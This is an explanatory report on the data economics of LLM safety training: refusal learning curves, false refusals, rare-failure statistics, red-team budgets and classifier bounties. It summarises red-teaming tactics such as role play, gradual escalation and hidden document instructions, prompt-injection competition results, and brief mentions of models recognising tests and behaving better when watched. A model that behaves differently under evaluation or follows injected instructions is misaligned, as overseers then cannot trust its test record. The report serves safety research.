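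The law might have a different shape for safety even with perfect raters, because it depends on there always being a slightly better answer to find. The law fitted even though the real gold scores did not exactly follow a normal distribution, but safety is often closer to yes or no. Once a chatbot reliably declines to write a scam email, a better refusal adds little. The gain from more comparisons could then stop earlier than the law predicts for common requests. Failures on rare requests would hardly affect an average over all prompts.

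General comparisons are a poor substitute for safety comparisons. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared clinicians' preferences between answers with their own safety ratings, and found that in 19.8% of the votes the preferred answer had no safety advantage on any measure. A developer with a million general comparisons should therefore count its safety comparisons separately and draw a separate learning curve for them.

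## How a model's refusals change with more safety examples

Several research teams have measured the finished model's responses, not just reward-model accuracy. They train copies of one model on different numbers of safety examples and test each copy on harmful and borderline prompts. In most of these experiments, the violation rate falls quickly and then flattens as the number of examples grows. The false refusal rate can keep rising after that, depending on what the extra examples contain.

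### The first experiments, in 2023

In an early experiment on the amount of safety data, Meta trained six versions of Llama 2 on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness samples, plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of its roughly 100,000 safety samples. Meta's own reward models then scored the answers. The average safety score rose with the share of safety data, while the average helpfulness score stayed about the same. The lowest safety scores, which belonged to the most dangerous answers, gradually disappeared.

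One prompt asked for spicy insults to use at a comedy roast. Versions of the model trained on 10% of the safety data or less wrote crude insults. The 25% version objected and then offered two mild jokes, and the 50% and 100% versions gave only advice about kinder humour. The answer's safety score rose from 0.18 at 10% to 0.91 at 25% and hardly changed after that. Its helpfulness score kept falling, from 0.66 at 10% to 0.38 at 100%.

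Meta also found that false refusals rose from one to eight on roughly 16,000 ordinary prompts, and from 15% to 27% on 210 borderline prompts, as safety data went from none to the full amount. The model trained on all the safety data refused an invitation to go for pizza, partly because the prompt called pineapple on pizza an abomination. That refusal got a safety score of 0.70, while the friendly answer from the model trained on half the data got 0.44, so a developer who looked only at safety scores would have mistaken the refusal for an improvement.

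Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, used far fewer safety examples. They trained three open models (Falcon and two from Meta's original LLaMA family) on 20,000 general instructions mixed with 100 to 2,000 safety examples. The harmful requests came from Anthropic's red-team data. GPT-3.5 wrote the safe answers, and the researchers reviewed them.

Without any safety examples, the smaller LLaMA model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Adding 100 examples made its answers less harmful, and adding 500 to 1,000 made them much less harmful without lowering its scores on general benchmarks. With 2,000, however, the model gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 borderline prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?"

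The limit of about 2,000 safety examples that Li and colleagues cite comes from this result. But 2,000 was the largest number that Bianchi and colleagues tried, and false refusals were already rising at smaller numbers. The team suspected that the training data contained too few borderline examples, and later experiments have largely supported this.

### How quickly violations fall

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, measured the early part of the curve in finer steps. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 20,000 general instructions plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples from the dataset Bianchi's team built. The table gives their results for randomly chosen examples, averaged over several draws. The last column covers attack prompts from the SALAD-Bench test.

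| Safety examples added | Average harm score (0 to 4) | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | – |
| 50 | 2.16 | 50.7% |
| 100 | 1.84 | 38.7% |
| 150 | 1.48 | 27.4% |
| 250 | 0.95 | 14.4% |
| 350 | 0.75 | 10.5% |
| 500 | 0.64 | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 7.1% |

The harm score fell by 0.21 with the first 50 examples, then by 0.32 and 0.36 with the next two batches of 50. A developer who ran a pilot with 50 examples would therefore have underestimated the value of the next hundred. By 500 examples, the score had nearly stopped falling.

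At $6 per example, the price assumed earlier, going from 50 to 250 examples would cost $1,200 and cut the attack success rate by 36 percentage points, or about $33 a point. Going from 500 to 1,000 would cost $3,000 and cut it by 1.6 points, or about $1,900 a point. The second purchase may still be worthwhile for a chatbot with millions of users, but it is much harder to justify than the first.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a Llama 3.1 model on 600 to 1,800 harmful requests with safe answers. The violation rate on 2,000 new prompts from the same source fell from 2.75% with 600 examples to 1.00% with 1,000. It was 0.70% with both 1,600 and 1,800.

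### Why false refusals can keep rising

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested whether the wording of the safe answers affects the second error rate. They took harmful requests from the dataset Pham's team used and had a model edit the answers into three styles. One was a bare refusal ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that"), another gave only the reasons the request was harmful, and the third gave the refusal followed by the reasons. They trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 256 to 2,048 of these examples, along with 1,024 general instructions.

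This table gives the false refusal rate on two sets of borderline prompts, averaged across the four models:

| Style of safe answer | 256 examples | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 51% | 61% | 66% | 70% |
| Refusal and reasons | 53% | 58% | 57% | 60% |
| Reasons only | 30% | 30% | 37% | 38% |

These rates are high partly because the test counted any answer with a disclaimer as a refusal, even if the answer went on to help. The differences between the rows are more informative. A model trained on 2,048 reasons refused fewer harmless prompts than one trained on 256 bare refusals.

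A bare refusal is the same whatever the user asked, so the model can learn when to produce it from alarming words alone. Reasons for refusing depend more on the request. For example, a warning that murder is a crime would make no sense in reply to a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). Reasons worked even better when they named the requested action. With 256 examples, the Llama model answered 75% of borderline prompts after training on these specific reasons, compared with 63% after training on generic ones.

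In another experiment, Kim and Kim trained models on reasons but added refusal statements for one keyword at a time. When the keyword was "shoot", the Llama model answered 72% of harmless questions about shooting, down from 88% without the refusal statements. Its answers about drugs, killing and stealing hardly changed. This is good evidence that the model had learned to associate refusal with the word.

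When false refusals rise like this, a developer can have too many safety examples even if labels are free. Going from 256 to 2,048 bare refusals lowered the average violation rate on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 2.5% to 0.75%, but raised false refusals by about 20 points. The extra examples therefore made the models worse overall, unless a one-point drop in violations matters at least as much as a rise of about eleven points in false refusals.

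False refusals do not always rise with more safety examples. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, they stayed between 11.4% and 13.0% with 600 to 1,800 examples. Their safe answers came from a different dataset, and they tested a narrower range of sizes. A developer should measure how false refusals change on its own data before assuming either pattern will hold.

### What borderline examples change

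Li and colleagues then kept 1,200 harmful requests in the training set and added borderline prompts with helpful answers. False refusals fell from 12.0% with no borderline prompts to 4.0% with 600 and 1.4% with 1,200. Violations rose slightly, from 0.85% to between 1.1% and 1.45%.

They also held the total at 2,400 examples and changed the mix of harmful requests and borderline prompts, this time testing on nine public benchmarks. With only harmful requests, the model averaged a 2.1% violation rate and a 56.5% false refusal rate. With only borderline prompts, the rates were 27.4% and 18.1%. With an even split, they were 4.4% and 27.7%. They named the evenly split dataset Less is Safer (LIS).

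LIS differs from the larger datasets in content as well as size. To isolate the effect of size, the researchers compared each large dataset with a random sample of 2,400 examples from it. They trained every model from the same starting point with the same settings. TRIDENT, which has two versions called Edge and Core, is a model-generated collection of harmful requests with no borderline prompts. WildJailbreak includes both harmful requests and borderline prompts.

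| Training data | Examples | Llama 3.1: violations | Llama 3.1: false refusals | Qwen 3.5: violations | Qwen 3.5: false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIS | 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% | 9.7% | 15.9% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, random | 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.1% | 5.1% | 35.4% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, full | 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% | 2.8% | 40.4% |
| TRIDENT-Core, random | 2,400 | 3.1% | 47.8% | 4.2% | 35.3% |
| TRIDENT-Core, full | 26,000 | 2.5% | 50.7% | 3.9% | 37.4% |
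| WildJailbreak, random | 2,400 | 17.7% | 36.8% | 10.2% | 33.2% |
| WildJailbreak, full | 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% | 10.1% | 28.5% |

Using all of TRIDENT-Core instead of a random 2,400 examples lowered violations by less than a point on both models and raised false refusals by two to three points. The full Edge set noticeably lowered violations only on Qwen, where false refusals rose by five points. In contrast, using more of WildJailbreak reduced false refusals on both models and also reduced violations on Llama. A larger dataset can therefore reduce false refusals if the extra examples include harmless requests.

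The name Less is Safer is misleading, because LIS led to more violations than either version of TRIDENT at either size. On Qwen, it had more than three times as many as the full Edge set. LIS came first on a combined score that weights violations and false refusals equally, but a developer may not want equal weights. On Qwen, LIS beats the full Edge set only if a point of violations matters less than about 3.5 points of false refusals. On Llama, the threshold is about nine points.

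Borderline examples also seem to help mostly with prompts that resemble them. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming words, both models wrongly refused about 6% of prompts after training on full WildJailbreak, while after training on LIS, Llama refused 35% and Qwen 19%. LIS did better on FalseReject, another borderline test, where Llama and Qwen wrongly refused 11% and 9% of prompts, compared with 49% and 56% for WildJailbreak. Li and colleagues had based their method of writing borderline prompts partly on the method used for FalseReject. Developers would do well to take borderline prompts from their own users' harmless requests that were refused.

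### Ten examples against a thousand

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tried far fewer examples. They worked mainly with s1.1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They trained it on each of three datasets of about 1,000 examples, and then on ten examples from each. The datasets were STAR-1, the filtered collection described earlier; DirectRefusal, which pairs harmful requests with short, fixed refusals; and R1-ACT, which teaches the model to assess whether a request is harmful before answering.

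| Training data | Examples | Violations, average of three tests | Violations, BeaverTails | False refusals, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.7% | 55.1% | 0% |
| DirectRefusal | 10 | 10.7% | 5.7% | 48.2% |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 0.5% | 1.2% | 50.2% |
| STAR-1 | 10 | 1.8% | 3.1% | 69.8% |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 1.6% | 17.1% | 50.8% |
| R1-ACT | 10 | 11.6% | 28.8% | 56.2% |
| R1-ACT | 959 | 1.6% | 40.0% | 18.8% |

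A model trained on ten examples from STAR-1 did almost as well on the three main safety tests as one trained on 1,000. One of those tests consisted of attacks based on real users' jailbreaks. The model trained on ten examples did better on BeaverTails, but it refused about 70% of harmless borderline questions, compared with 51% for the model trained on 1,000.

The R1-ACT results show most clearly how extra examples can help. Training on ten examples, all harmful requests, was enough to teach the model to refuse, but it also falsely refused 56% of borderline prompts. Training on the full dataset of 959 examples, which includes harmless requests that the model learns to assess and then answer, reduced false refusals to 19%.

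Safety examples can also damage a model's other abilities. When Xie and colleagues increased the number of DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600, the model's accuracy on reasoning problems fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. Meta and Bianchi's team saw no comparable loss, probably because they mixed safety examples with far more general data, while Xie's team trained on safety data alone.

The style of the answers mattered too. When the model first rewrote the DirectRefusal examples in its own words, training on the full set left it with an average reasoning score of 48.7%, compared with 18.5% for the original wording and 57.8% before any safety training. Rewriting the examples lowered the share of safe answers on the three main tests only from 99.5% to 96.3%. This is a problem for a developer who plans to train a reasoning model directly on people's written answers, because a rater's style will usually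 differ more from the model's own than another model's would.

### Does training activate what the model already knows?

The leading explanation for these results is that safety training activates knowledge the model gained in pretraining. Pretraining data includes a great deal of text about crime, poisons, fraud and the law, so the model can already recognise a dangerous request. It only has to learn to act on this knowledge when it answers. Training on ten examples from STAR-1 cut violations on BeaverTails from 55% to 3%. Ten examples can't describe the 14 kinds of harm in that test, so the model must already have had most of what it needed.

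Bianchi and colleagues found another sign of this when they asked models whether they agreed with hateful claims. Even the model with no safety training usually gave a safe answer, but it complied when instructed to write an argument for such a claim. Its ability to identify hateful claims didn't affect how it followed instructions.

Li and colleagues add that the model still has to learn which requests the developer wants it to refuse. Pretraining can't teach this, because developers may want different things refused. This version of the account fits the evidence better, since a model learns a general tendency to refuse from very few examples but needs many more to learn the exact boundary.

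The few-example results also depend on the choice of tests. After training on all of R1-ACT, the model gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of prompts on the three main tests and 40% on BeaverTails. Some of that gap may exist because a different classifier judged the BeaverTails answers. Even so, a developer who ran only the three main tests would have had no reason to look for the problem.

LIS also did much worse on public benchmarks than on new prompts from the same sources as its training data. On the new prompts, the chosen mix had a violation rate of 1.1% and a false refusal rate of 1.4%. On the benchmarks, the Llama model averaged 4.4% and 27.7%.

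Attacks are a harder test than plain requests. With 256 safety examples, the models trained by Kim and Kim complied with 0–6% of plain harmful requests. Their average compliance rate across four benchmarks that include jailbreaks and other difficult prompts was 13–27%, depending on the model and the style of the training answers.

Smaller changes in wording can matter too. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models on safety examples that phrased harmful requests as questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", and others on examples that phrased the same requests as instructions, such as "Write a guide to breaking into a house." The models trained on questions obeyed harmful instructions more often. This suggests that training did not simply activate a complete understanding of harm, because the grammar of the examples should then have made little difference.

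Later training can also undo the effect. Xie's model, s1.1-7B, is a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that other researchers had retrained for reasoning. Its violation rate on the three main tests was 17.2% before that retraining and 61.7% after it. The ten examples restored behaviour that Alibaba had already taught the model, probably with far more than ten examples, so the result doesn't show that ten would be enough for a model with no earlier safety training.

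Kim and Kim's experiment is a better guide to that case because it used models straight from pretraining. There, 256 examples were enough for plain requests. But recent web text contains many chatbot conversations, so even these models' pretraining data probably included refusals.

Developers can protect a model from this erosion by adding safety examples to later training. Pham and colleagues found that it helped to choose refusals of harmful requests and spread them across types of harm. With 100 examples chosen this way, the best version had a harm score 41% lower than a model fine-tuned without safety examples. Their abstract gives the added data as 0.05%, but 100 examples are 0.5% of 20,000 examples. With 1,000 examples, careful selection made little difference. The best harm score was 0.47, compared with 0.57 for random selection.

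The developer can therefore mix a small, well-checked set of examples into every later round of fine-tuning, and offer it to customers who adapt the model, without paying raters again.

### Larger models and the share of safety data

Larger models seem to need less safety data for the same result. Meta tried different mixtures of safety and helpfulness data for Llama 3 and found that the 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter model to reach comparable safety. The larger model was also better at distinguishing attacks from borderline prompts, so it balanced violations and false refusals better.

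Kim and Kim found a similar pattern when they trained 70- and 72-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models on the same 256 safety examples as the smaller models. The larger model had fewer false refusals in five of six comparisons, and its violation rate was about the same or lower. The exception was Llama trained on bare refusals, where the larger model refused 60% of borderline prompts and the smaller one 54%, so a more capable model can still learn to refuse too much from poor examples.

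A developer who runs trials on a small model before training a large one may therefore overestimate how much safety data the large one needs. The trials are still useful for comparing datasets, since the three answer styles ranked in a broadly similar order at both sizes.

### Will more capable models need more human data or less?

Alignment researchers disagree about where this trend leads. One side expects the need for human data to shrink because larger models learn from fewer examples, especially after pretraining. A developer may need very high-quality data only for the last few rounds of fine-tuning, and models could do most of the reasoning about which answers are good for people. In the extreme case, a model could learn everything about how people judge answers from unlabelled data. A developer would then need only a tiny amount of human data to train it to aim for answers that people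 would approve. An instruction such as "do what the user intends" contains very little information if the model already understands it.

The opposing argument is that reinforcement learning learns little from each example. Models that learned simple video games from scratch needed tens or hundreds of millions of samples, because a reward is only a single number. Even if safety training needs far fewer, it may still need many. Measurements of how models improve with size and data also suggest that a larger model can make up for missing data only up to a point. These measurements come from models trained from scratch, so they don't apply directly to fine-tuning, but some minimum amount of information must still come from people.

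There are also safety reasons to collect more human-labelled data. A model that can predict exactly how people will evaluate it could more easily exploit their mistakes. Training that relies mainly on the model's own judgements could go wrong in ways that nobody checks for. Developers might also prefer to supervise specialised tasks directly, and there are more of these tasks as models become more capable.

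The experiments with ten or a few hundred examples support the first side on ordinary refusals. The second side mainly worries that a capable model could behave well when people can judge its answers and badly when they can't. The experiments provide much less evidence about this, because none of the tests above was designed to detect it.

The two sides also disagree about how much developers would be willing to spend. One side proposes aiming for a few hundred hours of human feedback, rather than the thousands typically used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, so that safety costs developers little and they have no reason to skip it. The other side replies that developers would probably be willing to spend more than 1% of a model's training budget on alignment, which could pay for over 100 times as much feedback as they have used.

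The number of labels a model needs affects how a developer should organise the work now. If it needs hundreds of thousands, the developer has to train raters, check their work and guard against anyone who inserts bad labels on purpose. If it needs only a thousand, experts can debate every example, and the developer could consult the public on the difficult ones. Many developers will probably collect a large set of ordinary labels and a much smaller set that they check line by line.

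## Red-team data and rare failures

The violation rates in the previous section are averages, and a failure that happens once in 10,000 requests barely affects them. Eliminating that failure would lower the violation rate by only 0.01 percentage points, but a chatbot that answers 100 million requests a day would fail this way 10,000 times daily. A random test set of 2,000 prompts would have only an 18% chance of containing at least one case. The learning curve could therefore be flat while the model still had a serious weakness.

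Many real failures are about this rare. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used a second model to grade answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. They found about 63 cases of harassment, 4.6 of extremism and 3.7 related to self-harm per 100,000 answers. A developer who labelled 10,000 random answers would find less than one case of extremism on average, which is too few to train on.

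Developers therefore pay people to search for failures. Red-teamers try broad types of attack, such as role play, disguised wording, long conversations that gradually lead up to a request, and instructions hidden in a document the model will read. The prompts they collect are useful for training but can't show how common a failure is, because the red-teamers chose prompts that seemed likely to work.

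Williams and colleagues compared two ways of predicting whether a type of failure would become more or less common with a new model. One used difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and the other replayed a random sample of real conversations using the new model. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the difficult prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change in 7 of 13 cases, and the random sample did so in 12. For example, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, harmful answers about violent wrongdoing rose from 2.1% to 2.9% on the difficult prompts but fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 in real use. A developer needs red-team data for training and a separate random sample to measure how often the model fails.

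### How many clean tests are enough?

If a model fails on a share p of requests, the chance that n random tests all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

If n random tests produce no failures, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, which would cost about $30,000 at $1 a label. Showing that it is below 1 in a million would take about 3 million tests and cost about $3 million.

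A few failures in the sample raise the number of tests needed:

| Failures found | Upper limit on the rate | Tests needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8 / n | 78,000 |

The calculation assumes the labels are right. If raters notice only 80% of failures, the number of tests in the first row rises to 37,500. If they also wrongly flag one safe answer in 1,000, they will raise about 37 false alarms, and somebody has to recheck each one.

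The limit is higher for types of failure that nobody has thought of. Williams and colleagues sampled about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new type of misbehaviour. They concluded that any one new type could be no more common than about 1 in 35,000. The simple formula gives a limit of about 1 in 233,000, but they assumed that their automated audit would reliably notice a new type only after ten appearances, and they allowed for up to ten new types.

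The tests must also resemble real use. When the same team asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, it recognised at least 98.9% of conversations from standard evaluations as tests, and mistook 5.4% of the real ones for tests. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, a clean test record will overstate its safety.

### When an attacker chooses the prompt

The 3/n limit depends most of all on random sampling, and attackers don't choose prompts at random. Suppose an unusual phrasing gets past a model's refusals and appears in one in a billion ordinary requests. Random tests would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time and post it online for others.

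Attackers can also repeat a prompt that usually fails. If a model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt once in 1,000 attempts, an attacker who sends it 3,000 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. The 30,000 clean tests are therefore good evidence about accidental failures in ordinary use and very weak evidence about deliberate misuse.

### What it costs to find a failure

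At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and $1 a label, random sampling costs $10,000 for each failing example. Red-teaming is usually much cheaper. Touvron and colleagues found that expert red-teamers each wrote, on average, 1.8 prompts an hour that drew a violation from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. After several rounds of attacks and retraining, the rate fell to 0.45. At an illustrative $30 an hour, the cost of each such prompt rose from about $17 to $67.

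Even at the higher price, red-teaming is about 150 times cheaper than random sampling. The two methods would cost the same if about one random request in 67 produced a failure. A developer with a very unsafe early model can therefore find plenty of failures by labelling ordinary answers, but red-teaming becomes cheaper long before the model is ready for release.

The fall in yield is a sign of progress, but it makes a budget based on the first round too small. A developer who wants 200 failing examples in each of ten categories of harm would need about 1,100 hours at the early rate and 4,400 at the later one. At $30 an hour, that is $33,000 or $133,000. After each retraining, about 90% of the prompts that had worked in earlier rounds no longer did. Old prompts are therefore useful for checking that a weakness has not returned, but most no longer produce failures to train on.

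### Redwood Research's attempt to remove a rare failure

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research ran an early, carefully measured test of whether collecting more human labels could reduce a rare failure. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to block a model's continuations of short stories if a character got hurt in them. They treated a missed injury as a stand-in for a catastrophe.

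They began with 166,210 labelled story excerpts, about 10% of which contained an injury. They then collected three sets of examples aimed at the classifier's weaknesses:

- 1,492 that people wrote by hand
- 12,514 that GPT-3 produced by rephrasing the handwritten ones
- 4,904 that people wrote with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements

The researchers added each set in turn and removed the same number of ordinary examples, so every classifier trained on 166,210 labels. Any improvement therefore came from the kind of label, not the quantity.

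People needed an average of 13 minutes to find a new failure in the first classifier with the tool and 20 minutes without it. For the last classifier, the averages were 26 minutes with the tool and 44 without it. Adding 18,910 targeted examples, about 11% of the training set, roughly doubled the time needed to find a failure.

About 62% of the tool-assisted examples really contained an injury. Finding those at 13 to 26 minutes each would take roughly 660 to 1,320 hours, or $20,000 to $40,000 at $30 an hour. The project's own researchers could still find more blatant failures than the paid attackers did, because they used different tactics. More hours from the same attackers might not have exposed those failures.

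Random testing could not detect the improvement or rank the four classifiers, even with more than 200,000 judgements. The team labelled 100,033 new excerpts, each at least twice, and found 2,447 with injuries. The first and last classifiers each missed two of these, and one of the classifiers in between missed three.

All four also blocked about a quarter of the harmless excerpts. That did little damage in this project because the story model could write another continuation, but a chatbot that refused 25% of harmless requests would be close to useless.

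### What later classifiers changed

Anthropic's later classifiers greatly reduced that side effect. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Models generated the training examples from written rules, so people no longer had to label each one. In automated tests, a version focused on chemical weapons raised refusals in real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. In the same tests, it blocked over 95% of attacks, compared with 14% without classifiers.

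People still attacked the classifiers by hand. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counted an attack as serious if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. The paper compared an older system with one that reads each answer together with the request, and with a version that uses less compute because it sends only suspicious conversations to its larger classifier.

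| System | Red-team queries | Serious finds | Queries per find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 |
| Request and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 |

The number of queries per serious find doubled, but there were few finds. If the second system had been as weak as the first, 226,000 queries would have produced about four serious finds on average, with about a one-in-five chance of two or fewer. The third row makes it more likely that the improvement is real.

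Attacks that worked on all eight questions were harder still to find. Red-teamers found four against the older system, after an average of 27 hours each, and one against the second system after 100 hours. These figures exclude the hours of red-teamers who found none, so the total time spent per successful attack was higher.

No one in the bounty programme found such an attack on the two-stage version, but outside experts did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Finding no attack therefore shows only what one group of attackers could do with its time and tools. The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, and over 1,700 hours of red-teaming produced no attack that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions.

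### How developers set a red-team budget

The earliest large programmes mostly paid for a target number of conversations. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks from 324 people. They wanted at least about 1,000 attacks on each type of model, but collected 17,739 on one large model because they also needed comparisons to train a reward model. The size of the collection therefore depended partly on how much training data they wanted, not only on how many weaknesses remained.

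The red-teamers rated about 35% of their own attacks as successful. At $1.54 a conversation, that is about $4.40 per claimed success, although other raters often disagreed about what counted as one. Paying per conversation also rewarded speed. Some red-teamers reused a template that asked for an insult about one group after another, which increased the number of attacks without revealing much.

About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so the collection reflects fewer people's ideas than its size suggests. It contained no attacks on the models' ability to write code. In informal tests, the researchers also found a type of role-play attack that was missing from the data. A developer who wants variety should probably limit how many conversations each person contributes and recruit people with different skills.

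For Llama 2, Meta divided more than 350 red-teamers, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law, into small teams that each concentrated on one category of risk or type of attack. It ran several rounds over a number of months, as new versions of the model became available. This arrangement lets a developer move hours from categories where red-teamers now find few failures to those where they still find many.

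A small permanent team is another option. Ten full-time red-teamers wrote 1,000 prompts for Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, a public ranking that the company retired in January 2025. Each 2024 model gave seriously harmful answers to between 8 and 67 of the prompts. The lowest count had a margin of error of 8, so 1,000 difficult prompts could not reliably distinguish the best models from one another.

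Bounties pay for results instead of hours. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version of their classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for an attack that worked on all ten of their dangerous questions. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400), and nobody succeeded. Paying for that time at $30 an hour would have cost about $142,000. The version they attacked refused far more harmless requests than the later one with the 0.38-point increase, so their failure is not evidence that the later version is equally strong.

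Public competitions attract more attempts. The AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge ran for four weeks in March and April 2025 with a prize pool of $171,800, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). The organisers introduced new targets every week and gave prizes for the number of successful attacks, for speed and for being first. Prizes for the number of successful attacks encourage people to submit variations on one that already works, while prizes for being first encourage them to look for new attacks.

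*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a later competition in which 464 people tried to control AI agents through instructions hidden in material the agents read. Of their 271,588 attempts, 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. The organisers removed exact copies of an attack on the same model and target but counted slightly reworded ones, so the successful attacks probably exposed far fewer than 8,648 different weaknesses.

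### When to stop looking

A simple way to decide when to stop red-teaming is to sort the failures found by type and track the share that are of a new type. If 60 of the first 100 failures are of a new type but only 3 of the latest 100 are, more of the same testing will probably reveal few new types.

The Good–Turing estimate turns this idea into a probability. Suppose a developer tests 500 random conversations and finds 40 failures of 15 types, five of which appeared only once. The chance that the next conversation will reveal a new type is about

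types seen once / tests = 5 / 500 = 1%

The reasoning is that a conversation picked at random from the 500 has a 1% chance of containing the only example of its type, which would look new to someone who had seen only the other 499. The estimate requires no assumption about how many types exist.

This estimate can be badly wrong in small samples. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026), a paper on a method for grouping data, warns that a rule based on the estimate alone may stop too early for that reason. Frequent checking makes the problem worse, because if a developer checks after every batch and stops at the first low estimate, that estimate may be low only by chance.

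*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule that lets a developer check after every test whether the chance of finding a new type of failure has fallen below a threshold u. The rule works like a series of bets that the chance is below u. The bettor starts with $1 and chooses a bet size λ between 0 and 1. A test that reveals nothing new multiplies the money by 1 + λu, and a test that reveals a new type of failure multiplies it by 1 − λ(1 − u).

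If the true chance is u or higher, the money does not grow on average, so the probability that it ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. If it reaches $20, the developer can stop with 95% confidence that the true chance is below u. If u is 10% and the developer makes the largest bet, 32 tests in a row without a new type are enough, because 1.1^32 is about 21. A single new type would lose 90% of the money. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting points, which reduces the effect of a burst of early discoveries.

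The researchers tried this on 5,001 real sessions with AI coding agents, whose failures they sorted into 538 types. Stopping at the 10% threshold took an average of 3,045 sessions with a trusted label on each. When a cheaper model labelled every session and the researchers checked a random share, they needed only 896 trusted labels but 8,943 sessions. At $6 a label, this saves about $12,900, which is worthwhile if each extra session costs less than about $2.19 to run, leaving aside the model's labelling fee. (In the experiment, a model supplied even the trusted labels. In practice, a developer would probably want people to provide them.)

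The 10% threshold is still weak, because up to one session in ten could reveal a new type of failure. A lower threshold would take more tests. The rule also gives an insult the same weight as help with a weapon, so a developer should set a separate, much larger search budget for the most dangerous categories.

Most red-team data also violate the rule's main assumption, which is that the tests are random draws from real use or that the developer knows how much more likely each task was to appear in testing than in use. Red-teamers follow hunches and build on each other's successes, so a falling share of new failure types may mean that the team has run out of ideas. The developer can check this by bringing in different people or tools before concluding that the model has no more weaknesses.

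The search for new types of failure will never end if every wording counts as its own type, but it will end too soon if the types are too broad. Li, Hays and colleagues suggest treating a failure as new if the fixes already in place would not prevent it. For training, a developer may also want several examples of each type. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the Good–Turing idea to situations that have appeared in testing but fewer times than a chosen minimum.

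### Forecasting rare failures from smaller samples

A harmless answer can still be informative if the developer knows how likely the model was to give a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) calculated the probability of a harmful answer to each test prompt, mostly from the probabilities the model assigned to particular words. They then used the ten riskiest prompts to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts.

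Their formula assumes that the negative logarithm of the highest probability of a harmful answer falls by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The negative logarithm has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third twice more, the riskiest prompt has about a 1 in 460 chance among 10,000 prompts and a 1 in 60 chance among 100,000. A developer who saw only harmless answers in the first 1,000 tests would have had no warning of this increase.

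Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. This is accurate enough for deciding whether to investigate further, but not for certifying that a model is safe. The method also assumes that the larger set contains the same kinds of prompt as the smaller one and that attackers don't adapt to the model's answers.

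*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance of a harmful answer to a single prompt by sampling from an unsafe version of the model, made to give harmful answers more often. It weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If the original gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 attempts and the unsafe version once in ten, 100 samples from the unsafe version will contain about ten harmful answers to label. Getting ten from the original would take about a million samples.

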